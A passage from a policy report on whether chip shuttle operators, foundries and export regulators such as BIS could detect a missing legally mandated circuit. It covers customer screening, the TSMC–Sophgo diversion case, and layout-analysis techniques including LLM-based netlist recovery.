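Tiny Tapeout comes closest among the three. Its *FAQ* lists six pieces of text that every project must include, among them explanations of how the design works and how to test it. An automatic job fails if they are missing. But the designer writes the explanation, and Tiny Tapeout's *Terms and Conditions*, last updated in October 2024, free the company from any duty to verify, review or test a design. Projects can also include functional tests, which run the circuit in simulation. The designer writes these too, so they show whether the circuit does what its designer wanted.

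People look at individual designs on IHP's free runs. After the automatic tests, IHP takes about ten days to choose among the designs that passed, partly by how novel they are, so someone has to know roughly what each design is. One of IHP's mandatory criteria is "potential export restrictions", which also depends on what a chip can do, but IHP doesn't explain how it judges this.

There seems to be no public record of a shuttle refusing a design because of its function. Refusals may have happened privately, since Tiny Tapeout can turn down any design or customer at its sole discretion. Its FAQ also has a rule about credit, under which Tiny Tapeout may remove a project if the submitter copied someone else's work and changed the name on it.

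### What customers have to promise

To submit a design to Tiny Tapeout, a customer needs a way to pay and an account on GitHub, a site for sharing code. Tiny Tapeout asks for a shipping address only after the chips have been manufactured, because people may move in the meantime. So it can't learn where a chip is going until the chip exists, though it could still decide not to send it.

Tiny Tapeout's terms cover much more than its sign-up process suggests. Customers promise that they are not on US sanctions lists, controlled by anyone who is, or in a sanctioned place. The terms name Belarus, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia, Syria, Venezuela and five regions of Ukraine. Customers also promise that US arms export rules don't apply to the design, and that it falls into the least restricted categories of the ordinary export rules. Tiny Tapeout can demand documents to verify these promises, but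 the terms don't require it to.

Customers must also promise that the design complies with all applicable laws and is not intended for any illegal purpose. If a law required a permit check in motor controllers, someone who ordered a controller without the check would probably be in breach of contract. If Tiny Tapeout noticed, it could cancel the order or claim its losses from the customer.

wafer.space sells its slots through Crowd Supply, which offers free worldwide shipping, according to Crowd Supply's *GF180MCU Run 1*. Crowd Supply presumably has the buyer's payment details and address, while wafer.space has the layout.

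Conventional shared runs require more paperwork. HRL Laboratories, a research company in California with its own foundry service, requires customers to include export control documents in their design package, according to its *Commercial Foundry Services Multi-Project Wafer Terms & Conditions* (2025). Customers of the broker Muse fill in a form with separate sheets for contact details and export information before even a trial submission, according to the guide *Tapeout*.

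Georgia Tech's *Export Questionnaire for Chip Fabrication* requires the designer to state whether the chip is specially designed for a military application and whether arms export rules or encryption controls apply to it. The person placing the order just ticks boxes, so the form would not stop a determined liar. It does make an honest designer think about the rules, and it leaves a signed record if an answer turns out to be false.

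The main US foundry regulation doesn't require the open operators to copy this. It concerns logic chips at 16/14 nm or below, according to JD Supra's *BIS Issues Export Control Compliance Requirements for Semiconductor Fabricators*.

### Why IHP only lends its chips

IHP's publicly funded runs have the strictest conditions on this channel. According to Tiny Tapeout's *Customer FAQs* (2025), the rescued Tiny Tapeout chips could go only to the European Union and Switzerland, and only on loan, because IHP had agreed to both conditions to get funding from the German research ministry.

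The same conditions applied to the next Tiny Tapeout run at IHP, in autumn 2025, even though customers paid for it. Halfacree quotes the loan terms in *Tiny Tapeout Opens an IHP Shuttle for Your Open Source Chip Designs*. The chips remain IHP's property, and IHP may ask for them back at the end of the two-year loan, though borrowers may keep the circuit board. Borrowers may not sell the chips or use them commercially, and need written approval to lend them to anyone else.

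An operator can thus control where chips go and keep a legal claim on them afterwards, and customers will accept it. IHP did this to satisfy a funder, and it applies the same terms to every chip, whether the chip encrypts data or draws a cartoon. The terms restrict only the chips, so the designers could live anywhere. Such terms would be much harder to impose on wafer.space's customers, who each receive a thousand dies and may sell them.

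### Published and closed designs

Tiny Tapeout publishes every design it accepts, along with its documentation, and requires a licence compatible with Apache 2.0. IHP required publication on its free runs and now gives a large discount for it. wafer.space lets customers choose whether to publish. ChipFoundry's precheck has no licence test, which suggests that ChipFoundry accepts closed designs, as Efabless did. Grabinski reports that IHP also lets customers who don't want to disclose their designs share a wafer with published ones on its open runs, at 20% below its regular price.

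Anyone can inspect a published design's layout before or after manufacture. Every Tiny Tapeout chip since the fifth run also carries a small memory that identifies the run, the public repository and the exact version of the files, as Tiny Tapeout's *Chip ROM* describes. Someone who finds one of these chips in a device can use this information to look up the files Tiny Tapeout published for it.

Inspection has also become much easier. Mordvintsev's *Tiny Tapeout Explorer*, a free tool that runs in a web browser, reads a layout file, works out the transistors and their connections, and displays them in three dimensions. It can then simulate the circuit by treating each transistor as a switch. If the chip is meant to draw on a screen, the picture appears in the browser. The gallery includes a small copy of the Atari 2600 games console. The tool also opens files from the user's own computer,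 so an operator could use it on closed designs. However, establishing everything a circuit can do is harder than seeing it work, and recovering its function from the layout is a separate problem.

The designs are published, but nobody is required to read them, and no regulator, operator or volunteer group appears to have that job. Tiny Tapeout took in nearly 2,000 designs in 2026, and reading them at an hour each would take one person about a year. That person's salary would be a modest expense for a government but a large one for a small company that charges a few hundred dollars a design. The most likely readers are other hobbyists looking for ideas. They might notice something alarming, but they would be unlikely to notice that a legally required circuit was missing unless they knew about the requirement.

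### What the foundry sees

A small design may pass through two operators on its way to the foundry. Tiny Tapeout places its customers' shared chip on ChipFoundry's run, and ChipFoundry combines it with other customers' chips and sends the result to SkyWater.

SkyWater receives every shape on every layer because it needs them to make the masks. Its own acceptance tests mostly check geometry. SkyWater's *Error Messages* lists hundreds of rules, such as those against corners that miss a 0.005-micrometre grid. One rule allows a certain type of transistor only inside specific ready-drawn cells, presumably because SkyWater knows how those cells behave. A foundry can therefore already test whether part of a layout matches an approved drawing, though SkyWater does this for electrical reasons.

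The foundry may know very little about the people behind the designs. Under SkyWater's *Terms and Conditions*, the buyer promises that none of its staff, owners or funders is on a US sanctions or terrorist list, and that it will use the products lawfully. On a shuttle, the buyer is the operator, and the terms don't require it to name its own customers. These terms are only the default, though, and ChipFoundry may have a separate agreement that does require this. IHP is better placed to know who is behind the designs on its free runs, because it is both operator and foundry and receives each design directly from the person submitting it.

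Legal responsibility passes from the foundry down to the individual designer. SkyWater's terms make the buyer pay for claims that arise from weapons, medical equipment and several other uses for which SkyWater hasn't approved its products. Tiny Tapeout's terms make each designer solely liable for their design and require them to cover the company's losses if someone sues. The designer knows the most about the chip but could rarely afford to pay for serious harm.

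## How do foundries and governments screen orders for advanced chips?

Foundries that make advanced chips check who the customer is, who owns it and how powerful the finished chip could be. US export rules, which aim to keep powerful AI chips out of China, require most of these checks. The checks are far stricter than those for shuttle customers, but they don't include looking for a safety feature. The US tightened these rules after TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, produced at least 2 million AI dies that ended up with a company it was not allowed to supply.

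### How TSMC's dies reached Huawei

In 2019 the US Commerce Department put Huawei, the Chinese maker of phones, network equipment and AI processors, on its Entity List. Suppliers need a licence to ship American technology to the foreign organisations on this list. In 2020 the department extended the restriction to chips that foreign foundries make for Huawei with American tools, and TSMC stopped supplying the company that September.

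In October 2024, the research firm TechInsights took apart an Ascend 910B, one of Huawei's AI processors, and found a die that TSMC had made. TechInsights told TSMC, which told the US Commerce Department. Reuters reported later that month that the die matched one TSMC had made for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer with ties to the bitcoin-mining company Bitmain, and that TSMC had stopped shipping to Sophgo.

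Sophgo denied any direct or indirect business relationship with Huawei and said it had sent TSMC a detailed report to prove it. US officials don't seem to have believed this, since the Commerce Department added Sophgo to the Entity List in January 2025. John Moolenaar, who chairs the US House Select Committee on China, calls Sophgo a Huawei front company in a letter quoted in the committee's *Moolenaar* (2026). He dates the shipments to 2023 and 2024 and says Huawei obtained "millions" of dies.

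More exact figures are estimates. Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, reported in March 2025 that government sources put the number of TSMC dies at more than 2 million. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, estimated a month later that TSMC's dies were enough for 800,000 Ascend 910Bs, which use one die each, and 1.05 million Ascend 910Cs, which use two. That comes to 2.9 million dies. Lennart Heim, then at the research organisation RAND, also estimated nearly 3 million. These figures are consistent because Allen's is a minimum.

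In April 2025, Reuters reported that TSMC could face a fine of $1 billion or more. The maximum fine is twice the value of the goods, so a $1 billion fine would mean TSMC had sold at least $500 million worth of dies. It is unclear whether the US Commerce Department has fined TSMC since.

The Financial Times reported in October 2024 that TSMC had alerted the department after a customer ordered a chip resembling the 910B. This may have been a separate attempt that TSMC caught by itself, or another account of the Sophgo case. TSMC also reportedly dropped a customer in Singapore, PowerAIR, in early 2025 after reviewing its clients. But TSMC had made huge numbers of dies for Sophgo before anyone stopped it, and an outside firm discovered them when it opened the finished product.

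### Why a foundry can miss this

TSMC had the complete layout of Sophgo's die. *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), usually called the Foundry Due Diligence Rule, explains why a complete layout is often not enough. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs US export controls, issued the rule three months after the teardown.

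A foundry's contract with its customer may forbid it to analyse the design file, which the customer regards as a trade secret. Even with permission, it is hard to tell from a layout how fast the chip will be. Foundries therefore relied heavily on customers' own figures, and customers who wanted to get around the controls had a reason to give false ones. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule* also describes this as a substantial difficulty for foundries.

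Packaging makes screening harder because a foundry often ships bare dies to another company, which may combine several of them or add high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacks of fast memory chips that sit beside an AI processor. The finished product can then exceed the legal limit even though no single die does. In 2023, BIS published a warning sign for products with more than 50 billion transistors and HBM, but it later found that chips with fewer transistors could also exceed the limit. A foundry with an order for a chip with, say, 45 billion transistors had no guidance on whether to believe the customer.

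The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decided to rely on the manufacturing process and the number of transistors in the finished product, because both are harder to lie about. A foundry always knows which process it is using, and it can work out the transistor count, with the packaging company's help if necessary.

### The presumption

The Foundry Due Diligence Rule covers logic chips made at the 16/14 nm node or below, and any logic chips with non-planar transistors, whose current-carrying part stands up from the silicon instead of lying flat. A foundry or packaging company that wants to export such a chip must presume that the chip is a controlled AI chip meant for data centres. Unless the company can rebut this presumption, it needs any licence the law requires for that kind of AI chip.

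The legal limit itself depends on computing power. BIS uses a measure called total processing performance:

TPP = 2 × trillions of multiply-adds per second × bits per number.

US export rules score a chip's total processing performance by multiplying its speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the bit length of those operations, counting each multiply-and-add as two operations. A data-centre chip is controlled if it scores at least 4,800, or if it scores at least 1,600 and has a score of at least 5.92 per square millimetre. Nvidia's B300 has a published speed of 13,500 trillion 4-bit operations a second, counted the same way, so it scores 54,000.

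Under the January 2025 rule, a foundry can rebut the presumption only with support from someone the US government has more reason to trust than an unknown customer. The customer's statement that the chip is below the limit is not sufficient on its own.

| Who supports the claim | What they attest | Could a designer based in China use this route? |
|---|---|---|
| An approved designer, from a list of 33 companies such as Nvidia, Apple and Sony | The chip's computing power is below the limit | No |
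| An authorised designer, based in Taiwan or certain other countries, mostly US allies | The same, and the foundry reports the customer to BIS | No |
| The foundry, if it packages the chip itself outside China and other restricted countries | The transistor count is below the threshold | Yes, but press reports describe the route as closed since November 2026 |
| An approved packaging company, from a list of 24 | The transistor count is below the threshold | Yes, but much more restricted since November 2026 |

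Neither an authorised designer nor its ultimate parent may be based in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, a group that includes China. The designer must also give the foundry information to pass on to BIS.

### Counting transistors

Under the rule's text, a finished product can meet the transistor threshold in either of two ways. It can have fewer than 30 billion transistors, with or without HBM. Alternatively, it can contain no HBM and have fewer than 35 billion transistors if exported in 2027, or fewer than 40 billion if exported in 2029 or later. HBM therefore makes no difference until 2027, because the only threshold before then is 30 billion.

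Under the rule, a transistor count below 30 billion is enough on its own, but some law firms describe the test differently. WSGR, for example, says the foundry must attest to two facts together, the first being either a count below 30 billion or the absence of high-bandwidth memory (HBM).

The text is also unclear in places. BIS gave no higher threshold for 2028, perhaps by mistake. One paragraph appears to require foundries to presume that chips *below* the thresholds are controlled, but BIS explains the opposite in its introduction, and that version makes much more sense.

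A foundry can estimate a chip's transistor count by multiplying the die's area by the number of transistors its process can fit into a square millimetre. The estimate is usually too high, because no real design fills the whole die at maximum density, but a chip that passes on this estimate would also pass on its true count. In close cases, the foundry can use standard design software to count the transistors in the layout file. The BIS test uses the layout file only for this count.

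The 2025 rule's threshold of 30 billion transistors could have given TSMC a reason to stop Sophgo's order without having to discover who was behind it. TSMC's first 7 nm process fits about 90 million transistors into a square millimetre, so a die reaches the threshold at about 330 mm². The main die of Huawei's original Ascend 910 measured 456 mm², which works out to roughly 41 billion transistors. If Sophgo's die was about that size, TSMC would have had to treat it as controlled, unless a count from the layout file came out much lower. The same die would have been below the earlier warning sign of 50 billion.

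### Questions about the customer

For each authorised designer, the foundry must also complete a questionnaire. CustomsMobile's *Authorized Integrated Circuit Designer Know Your Customer (KYC) Vetting Form* reproduces the version in force in August 2026, which has 21 yes-or-no questions. Among other things, the foundry has to answer:

- whether the company lacks a website;
- whether public company records contradict what it says about its business;
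- whether its senior managers or technical leaders overlap with an organisation on a US government screening list;
- whether any company in its ownership chain has its headquarters in a restricted country;
- whether it is paying more than the market price.

A "yes" to any question raises a concern but doesn't end the deal. The foundry has to write down how it resolved the concern, and an unresolved one is a red flag that the foundry must investigate further before proceeding.

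These are sensible questions for catching a hastily created shell company. They would probably work less well against a company with real engineers, an office and its own products, especially if its link to the final buyer was informal. Sophgo, an established chip designer, would have failed the ownership question because it was a Chinese company, but most of the other questions would have revealed little. The questionnaire also doesn't require any description of the circuit. The closest question is whether the stated use fits the customer's business.

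Every quarter, the foundry sends BIS the completed questionnaire, the designer's name and address, and the name and quantity of each product that is, or is presumed to be, a controlled AI chip. BIS does not receive the layout or netlist. The report for August to October 2026, for example, was due at the end of November.

BIS put this duty on foundries because few companies can make such chips, while many more design or package them. It expected 1,704 extra submissions taking 385 hours in total, or about 14 minutes each. That seems optimistic if a foundry has to trace a chain of shareholders through several countries. Still, foundries are a good choice because a handful of them can report on almost everyone in the market.

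### Was the rule still in force?

The authorised category was meant to be temporary. Designers originally had to apply for approved status by 13 April 2026 to keep using it. In April, BIS's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved the date to 31 December. After that, a designer counts as authorised only if it has applied for approved status, and only for 180 days after applying. BIS expected the extension to result in about 20 more approved designers.

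A more serious uncertainty came from the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS published the day before the foundry rule. The two were meant to work together. The foundry rule required foundries to treat an unverified chip as a controlled advanced AI chip, and the AI Diffusion Rule required a licence to export such chips anywhere in the world. In May 2025, BIS announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. The foundry rule's presumption stayed in the regulations, but it became less clear that a foundry needed a licence to send unpackaged dies to an unapproved designer outside China.

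On 31 May 2026, BIS confirmed that chips for companies with headquarters or a parent in China had needed a licence since 2023, even if the recipient was in another country (Quartz, 2026). This clarification helps if the foundry knows about the Chinese parent, but is less useful against a front company that hides one.

Moolenaar addressed the remaining gap in his letter, which the House Select Committee on China published on 10 August. He wanted BIS to state that the foundry rule still applied, either in guidance or by formally withdrawing the AI Diffusion Rule and writing a separate worldwide licence requirement for foundries. He also wrote that many companies already seemed to be following the stricter interpretation. Foundries may therefore have kept checking orders despite the legal doubt, but a foundry that wanted to check less had an argument for doing so.

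### The November 2026 rule

BIS answered with a new interim rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November. The rule leaves designers in places where advanced AI chips need a licence with fewer ways to rebut the foundry presumption. It also formally withdraws the AI Diffusion Rule. In its announcement, BIS (2026) described the rule as a measure on remote access to AI chips in foreign data centres and didn't mention foundries.

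Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule restores earlier licence requirements for China and several other groups of countries, and adds Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because of the risk that chips will be diverted. The law firm notes that the changes to the foundry presumption affect designers that are neither approved nor authorised, and depend on where the designer or its ultimate parent is based.

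The route through trusted packaging companies seems to be the most affected. The Korean trade press report *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026) describes a sharp reduction in this "fast track" and says the aim of the cut is to stop Chinese companies from getting advanced chips through shell companies in third countries.

TSMC responded within days. It halted affected orders at 16 nm and below unless the customer got a US licence, according to two people familiar with its instructions who spoke to Reuters (The Straits Times, *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs*, 2026). Chinese designers could generally still use its 28 nm and 40 nm processes if their chips had no high-bandwidth memory and needed no advanced packaging. TSMC said only that it knew about the new rules and would comply where they applied.

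The same sources said TSMC now checks customers more closely, looking at where they operate, their parent companies and major shareholders, who will package the chips and how they will be shipped. The checks also apply to orders placed through subsidiaries and intermediaries in Taiwan, the United States, Europe, Japan and South-east Asia. These checks address the weakness in the Sophgo case much more directly than asking whether a company has a website.

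Samsung also suspended some shipments to China, though the size of the suspension is unknown. 박 (2026) names Baidu's chip business Kunlun and TikTok's owner ByteDance as Samsung customers in *美 수출통제 강화에 삼성·TSMC, 중국행 첨단 칩 일부 출하 중단*, a Korean news report that draws on the Financial Times. Phone chips are also affected, because manufacturers can no longer avoid the licence requirement by showing that a chip is not for AI. An industry source quoted in the report expected Washington to grant most licences for phone chips, but feared that the delay would disrupt production. Morales (2026) adds in *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers* that chips for televisions and cars are also at risk.

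Before November, TSMC could examine certain Chinese designs and clear those that were weak enough. According to The Straits Times, it can no longer do this for the affected customers. Two identical phone chips can therefore be treated differently because one designer is in Taiwan and the other is in China. BIS has accepted more delay for harmless products so that it can rely less on technical checks that a customer might defeat.

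Under the November rule, TSMC would have needed a licence to make Sophgo's 7 nm dies whether or not it suspected a connection to Huawei. Sophgo was openly Chinese and, if the US government is right, concealed only that connection. A front company in a country without a licence requirement is harder to catch, because the foundry has to discover the Chinese owner before the stricter treatment applies.

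### Would these checks notice a missing safety feature?

Foundry screening would not reveal that a chip lacks a required security circuit. Suppose a law required every data-centre AI chip to contain a circuit that reports on large training runs, and a designer sent TSMC a layout without it. TSMC would check the designer's name against the approved list, ask for the chip's computing power and, if necessary, count its transistors. An AI chip has tens of billions of transistors, so omitting a circuit of a few million would lower the count by far less than one per cent, and a lower count makes the chip look less suspicious.

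Approved status also isn't evidence of whether a particular chip contains a particular circuit. BIS grants it based on a company's export record, ownership and ability to prevent diversion, which are reasons to believe that the company will report its chips' computing power accurately.

The rule wasn't designed for this, so it shouldn't be judged a failure. It shows that a government can make foundries collect and report customer information, even across borders. It also shows that regulating something a foundry can measure, such as area or node, is much easier than regulating something it would have to understand.

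Chips on the open 130 nm and 180 nm kits don't reach even the first step, because the presumption starts at 16/14 nm. They are also a very long way below the limit on computing power. The 180 nm die imagined earlier would perform 0.4 trillion 4-bit operations a second. Its TPP would be

0.4 × 4 = 1.6,

or one three-thousandth of 4,800. With about 4 million transistors in its million gates, it would be 7,500 times below the threshold of 30 billion. And if someone put it in the same package as an advanced chip, its transistors wouldn't count at all, since the foundry adds up only the dies made at 16/14 nm or below or with non-planar transistors.

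The questionnaire would also suit this market poorly, because a hobbyist with no company website and a personal email address would raise two red flags regardless of the chip.

### Sanctions at older nodes

Foundries with older processes still have legal duties. Most importantly, they may not supply organisations on the Entity List without the necessary licence, and for many of those organisations they need one even for ordinary chips. Separate sanctions forbid most business with certain people, companies and governments. US law also requires a licence for ordinary goods if the exporter knows that they will help someone make nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. An exporter counts as knowing this if it is aware of a high probability, so it can't avoid the requirement by ignoring obvious signs.

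In November 2024, BIS fined GlobalFoundries $500,000 for sending 74 unlicensed shipments of wafers, worth $17.1 million, to SJ Semiconductor in China between February 2021 and October 2022. SJ Semiconductor, which packages and tests chips, had been on the Entity List since December 2020 because of its links to SMIC, China's largest foundry. GlobalFoundries needed a licence because of who the recipient was, regardless of how advanced the wafers were.

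GlobalFoundries blamed a data-entry error, made before the listing, that kept its screening from catching SJ Semiconductor's part in the transactions. It reported the shipments itself and cooperated with the investigation. The fine was about 3% of the value of the goods, or less than $7,000 a shipment. That is lenient, but BIS usually reduces penalties for companies that report their own violations, and heavy fines for honest mistakes could discourage companies from reporting them.

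The case shows how basic this kind of screening is. SJ Semiconductor was on a public list under its own name, but GlobalFoundries, a large company with export-control staff, missed it for 20 months. A small foundry or shuttle operator with fewer staff could easily make a similar mistake, though it would have far fewer shipments to check.

How these duties apply to a shuttle depends partly on where its chips are made. SkyWater makes its chips in Minnesota, so US export rules cover them. Dies that GlobalFoundries makes in Singapore may fall under the same rules if they contain enough American content or depend on certain American technology. In some cases, the rules apply only if those dies are going to particular recipients. Singapore also has its own export controls. In either case, the shuttle operator has to check who it sends the chips to.

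This check is short for most private customers. A person in France could order a thousand motor controllers for drones without matching any list, and the chips would be too simple to need a licence on grounds of performance. The order might deserve questions if the drones were for an army or a country at war. But a missing permit check wouldn't make the sale a sanctions violation, and a foundry could carry out all these duties correctly and still make the chips.

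## Can a layout file show that a mandated feature is missing?

A layout file contains enough information to show whether a digital chip has a particular circuit and whether anything else on the chip can bypass it. For small designs, software can now do most of this analysis. But the file doesn't show whether the law requires the circuit, because that often depends on how the owner will use the chip.

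### From shapes to a readable circuit

A program first has to find the transistors, which form wherever a strip of polysilicon crosses active silicon. It then follows the metal wires and the vertical connections between layers to see what each transistor is joined to. This step is routine, and free tools already do it when they compare a layout with its netlist.

Reverse engineers often have a harder job because they start with a finished chip. They strip it layer by layer, photograph each layer with an electron microscope and work out the shapes from the pictures. Dust or uneven etching can make one wire look broken or two wires look joined, and *Reversing the Clock* (2026) treats both errors as a normal part of netlists recovered this way. *SoK* (Karadağ, Klix and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 187 papers, criticises most methods for the later steps because they assume a netlist without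 errors. That assumption is reasonable for an operator with the layout file, which contains the exact shapes.

The next step is to group transistors into logic gates. Most digital designers use the standard cells in the kit, so a program mainly has to recognise patterns the foundry has published. In January 2025, Mordvintsev's *TinyTapeout VGA Circuits Simulator* reported that a script written as a personal project could rebuild and simulate a circuit from its layout file alone. The script could identify the function of almost all of SKY130's standard cells. If the cells are unfamiliar, the program has to divide up the network of transistors and work out each gate from its connections, as *CRESS* (2026) describes.

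The netlist recovered from a layout has no names and no visible structure, so reverse engineers call it a "sea of gates". To find the registers, programs group flip-flops that share a control signal or connect to the same neighbours, since these usually hold the bits of one number. The programs then compare the logic between registers with a library of known adders, counters and other blocks. *RELIC-GNN* (2025) reports a method that works on netlists of millions of gates and can pick out the registers that keep track of a circuit's current step.

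Published accuracy figures for these steps are somewhat suspect. Karadağ and colleagues could reproduce the key results of only seven of the 187 papers, mostly because few researchers had published usable tools and data. They also found no method that reliably automated the whole job.

AI agents have since come much closer for small circuits. *Verified Netlist-to-RTL Recovery with LLM Agents* (Efe, Uludag and Karpuzcu, 2026) presents LOCA, which turns a netlist without names into readable circuit code. LOCA cuts the netlist into pieces, each containing all the logic that determines the next values of a group of related flip-flops. A separate agent rewrites each piece, and a formal tool either proves that the new code behaves identically or returns an example where it differs. More agents then join the pieces, with a proof at every step, so LOCA accepts only code proven to behave like the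 original netlist.

Efe and colleagues counted a run as successful if the final code was proven equivalent to the netlist and had over 60% fewer basic logical operations. LOCA succeeded at least once on 17 of 21 combinations of AI model and circuit, compared with 6 when the same models were given the whole netlist at once.

| Circuit | Gates | AI model | Successful runs | Median model cost per run |
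|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12-bit counter | 110 | Claude Haiku 5.5 | 10 of 10 | $0.04 |
| Queue for 16 values | 486 | Claude Haiku 5.5 | 10 of 10 | $0.28 |
| Serial port controller | 882 | Claude Haiku 5.5 | 9 of 10 | $0.71 |
| Small RISC-V processor | 1,648 | GPT-6.1-sol | 3 of 3 | $5.89 |
| Part of an Intel 80386 processor (earlier version of LOCA) | 20,794 | GPT-6.1-sol | 1 of 2 | $25.22 |

These sizes cover much of what people order from Tiny Tapeout, where a tile holds about a thousand cells, but a full wafer.space slot could hold a million gates, almost 50 times the largest circuit in the table. Smaller circuits can also be difficult. Two of the three main models failed on a controller with only 111 gates, and LOCA failed in all three runs on a cipher with 3,375 gates. The cipher result matters here because a circuit that checks permits would also consist largely of cryptography.

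Disguising the netlist without changing its function made little difference, and LOCA still succeeded in 35 of 39 runs. Some other protections stopped it from recovering the original design. This is a serious problem for a reverse engineer, but less so for a shuttle operator, who can refuse a design that nobody can read.

Operators don't need any of this for designs with published source code, because they can start from the code and use the ordinary comparison to confirm that the layout matches its netlist. Recovery matters for the closed designs that wafer.space accepts.

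### Is the approved block there?

Return to the law that makes every drone motor controller check a permit, and suppose that it prescribes an approved permit checker, which turns on a signal only when the permit is valid. The presence test asks whether the customer's netlist contains this block. If B is the approved block, the netlist passes if some part of it, N, satisfies

N(x, s) = B(x, s) for every input x and every state s,

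where the state is the set of values in the flip-flops, and both sides give the block's outputs and its next state. B has to include the authority's public key, since otherwise the checker might accept signatures from someone else.

Comparing N with B is fairly easy once a program has found N. Finding N is harder, because the number of places to look can grow exponentially with the size of the circuit. *Target Circuit Matching in Large-Scale Netlists Using GNN-Based Region Prediction* (Seo, Seo and colleagues, 2025) shortens the search by training a neural network to rank regions by how likely they are to contain the block. An exact search then examines the best candidates first. In the paper's tests, this method found every copy of the block.

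An exact search can still miss a block if design software has rearranged its gates. For example, a × (b + c) contains an adder for b and c. The expression a × b + a × c always gives the same result, but no part of it adds b to c. *Functional Matching of Logic Subgraphs* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses a broader definition, in which a circuit contains a block if the circuit could be rearranged, without changing what it does, into one where the block appears.

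Zheng and colleagues trained a neural network to recognise whether a circuit contains a given block, partly using circuits built from SkyWater's open cells. It was right 93.8% of the time on average, while methods that compared only structure did little better than chance. At that rate, checking 2,000 designs would produce about 124 mistakes. The real error rate could well be higher, because the test circuits had only one output each and the circuits without the block came from unrelated designs. This is accurate enough to choose designs for closer inspection, but not to reject them.

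A regulator could avoid most of this difficulty by publishing the block as a finished layout and forbidding changes to it. Testing for the block would then mean comparing shapes, much as ChipFoundry already does with its standard frame.

### Can anything bypass the block?

A chip can contain a perfect permit checker and ignore it. The non-bypass test therefore asks whether the controlled output is off whenever the permit signal is off. If p is the permit signal and y is the output that drives the motor, the chip passes if

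p(x, s) = 0 implies y(x, s) = 0,

for every input x and every state s that the chip can reach.

A tiny circuit is enough to show how the two tests differ. Let r be a request to turn the motor, and let the approved block be a single gate that computes r AND p. A chip with the output

y = r AND p

passes both tests. Now add a second path to the output, from a signal t:

y = (r AND p) OR t.

The second chip still contains the approved gate, so it passes the presence test. The table lists what both chips do when the permit is off.

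| Request r | Permit p | Second signal t | r AND p | (r AND p) OR t |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | **1** |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | **1** |

The second chip fails the non-bypass test because its motor turns without a permit in the last two rows. The non-bypass test isn't sufficient alone either, because a chip would pass without ever checking a permit if p were a wire that is always on. The presence test is therefore also needed, to establish that p is the output of the approved checker.

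A program can check a circuit with three inputs and no memory by trying all eight input combinations. Adding flip-flops soon makes this impractical, because n flip-flops can hold 2ⁿ states. The eight-bit counter has 256 states, while a circuit with 100 flip-flops has about 10³⁰, far more than any computer could visit one at a time.

Model checking is a way of proving such a property without visiting every state. The program looks for a condition F, called an inductive invariant, that meets three requirements:

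- F is true when the chip starts.
- If F is true at one tick of the clock, it is true at the next.
- Whenever F is true, the property holds.

Suppose t in the second chip is a flip-flop that starts at 0, and its next value is t AND r. The condition "t = 0" works as F. It is true at the start, and it stays true because 0 AND r is 0. While t is 0, the output is r AND p, so the motor stays off without a permit. This version of the chip is safe because it never reaches the table rows where t is 1, which made it look unsafe.

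If the next value of t were r, a model checker would find a counterexample. A request at one tick would set t to 1, and the motor would turn at the next tick, with or without a permit. The designer or the operator could replay these two steps in a simulator to see the fault.

Finding F can take a long time. In *Proof-Carrying Hardware via IC3*, Isenberg and Wehrheim (2014) used a program to prove automatically that multipliers matched their specifications. It took 0.28 seconds for an 8-bit multiplier, 55 seconds for a 32-bit one and 20.5 hours for a 128-bit one. The parts of a larger circuit interact in more ways, so the program has to consider more conditions, and more complicated ones.

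Multipliers are notoriously hard to verify, and non-bypass is a much weaker property than a complete specification. The program can ignore any logic that affects neither the permit nor the output, which may be most of the chip. Newer results are also encouraging. LOCA's two final proofs for each circuit took a combined median of 2 seconds and a maximum of 251 seconds, though Efe and colleagues say such proofs still limit the size of design they can handle. *Neural Model Checking* (2024) trained neural networks to represent the proofs and compared well with leading academic and commercial tools on 194 standard problems.

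The position of the gate matters more than the choice of tool. If the last gate before the motor pin is an AND gate with the permit signal p as one input, the proof takes one line, however complicated the rest of the chip is. If p enters in the middle of a processor instead, the program may have to analyze the whole processor. A law could require that the AND gate be the last gate before the motor pin.

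### Does the law apply to this chip?

Neither test is much use until someone has decided that the chip needs a permit checker. Most shuttle customers make chips that can legally omit it, such as a circuit that draws pictures on a screen. The scope test is deciding whether the law covers a chip, and a layout file often doesn't contain the information needed to decide.

Suppose two people order the same motor controller, one for a drone and one for a desk fan, under a law that covers only drones. Only the first order breaks the law. A program that looks only at the layout must give the same answer for both, so it will be wrong about one. Faster computers and better AI models can't fix this, because the two files are identical.

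General-purpose processors are an even harder case. Their layouts show which instructions they can carry out and how much memory and how many pins they have, but the owner supplies the program later. According to Efabless' *Caravel SoC*, the data sheet for the company's standard frame, the frame's processor starts by reading its program from a separate memory chip. Even Efabless, which drew every part of that processor, couldn't have told from the layout what it would be used for.

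Karadağ and colleagues call the last step of reverse engineering "sensemaking", which means interpreting a recovered circuit in the setting where people use it. They found only manual work by experts at this step. AI models could probably make good guesses now. For example, six outputs that switch in a regular rotation suggest a three-phase motor, and an operator could then ask the customer what the motor is for.

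Even good guesses would produce many false alarms, though. Suppose 10 of 2,000 designs are really drone controllers and a program classifies 95% of designs correctly. It would flag nine or ten of the drone controllers, along with about 100 harmless designs. A person could follow up 110 cases a year, but would be relying on the customers' answers. A dishonest customer could claim that the chip controls a fan, and the reviewer couldn't disprove that from the layout.

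A law could instead define its scope by something visible in the layout file, such as any circuit that can drive a three-phase motor. It would then be possible to tell from the file whether the law applies, but a fan that uses such a circuit would also need a permit.

### What have searches for malicious circuits found?

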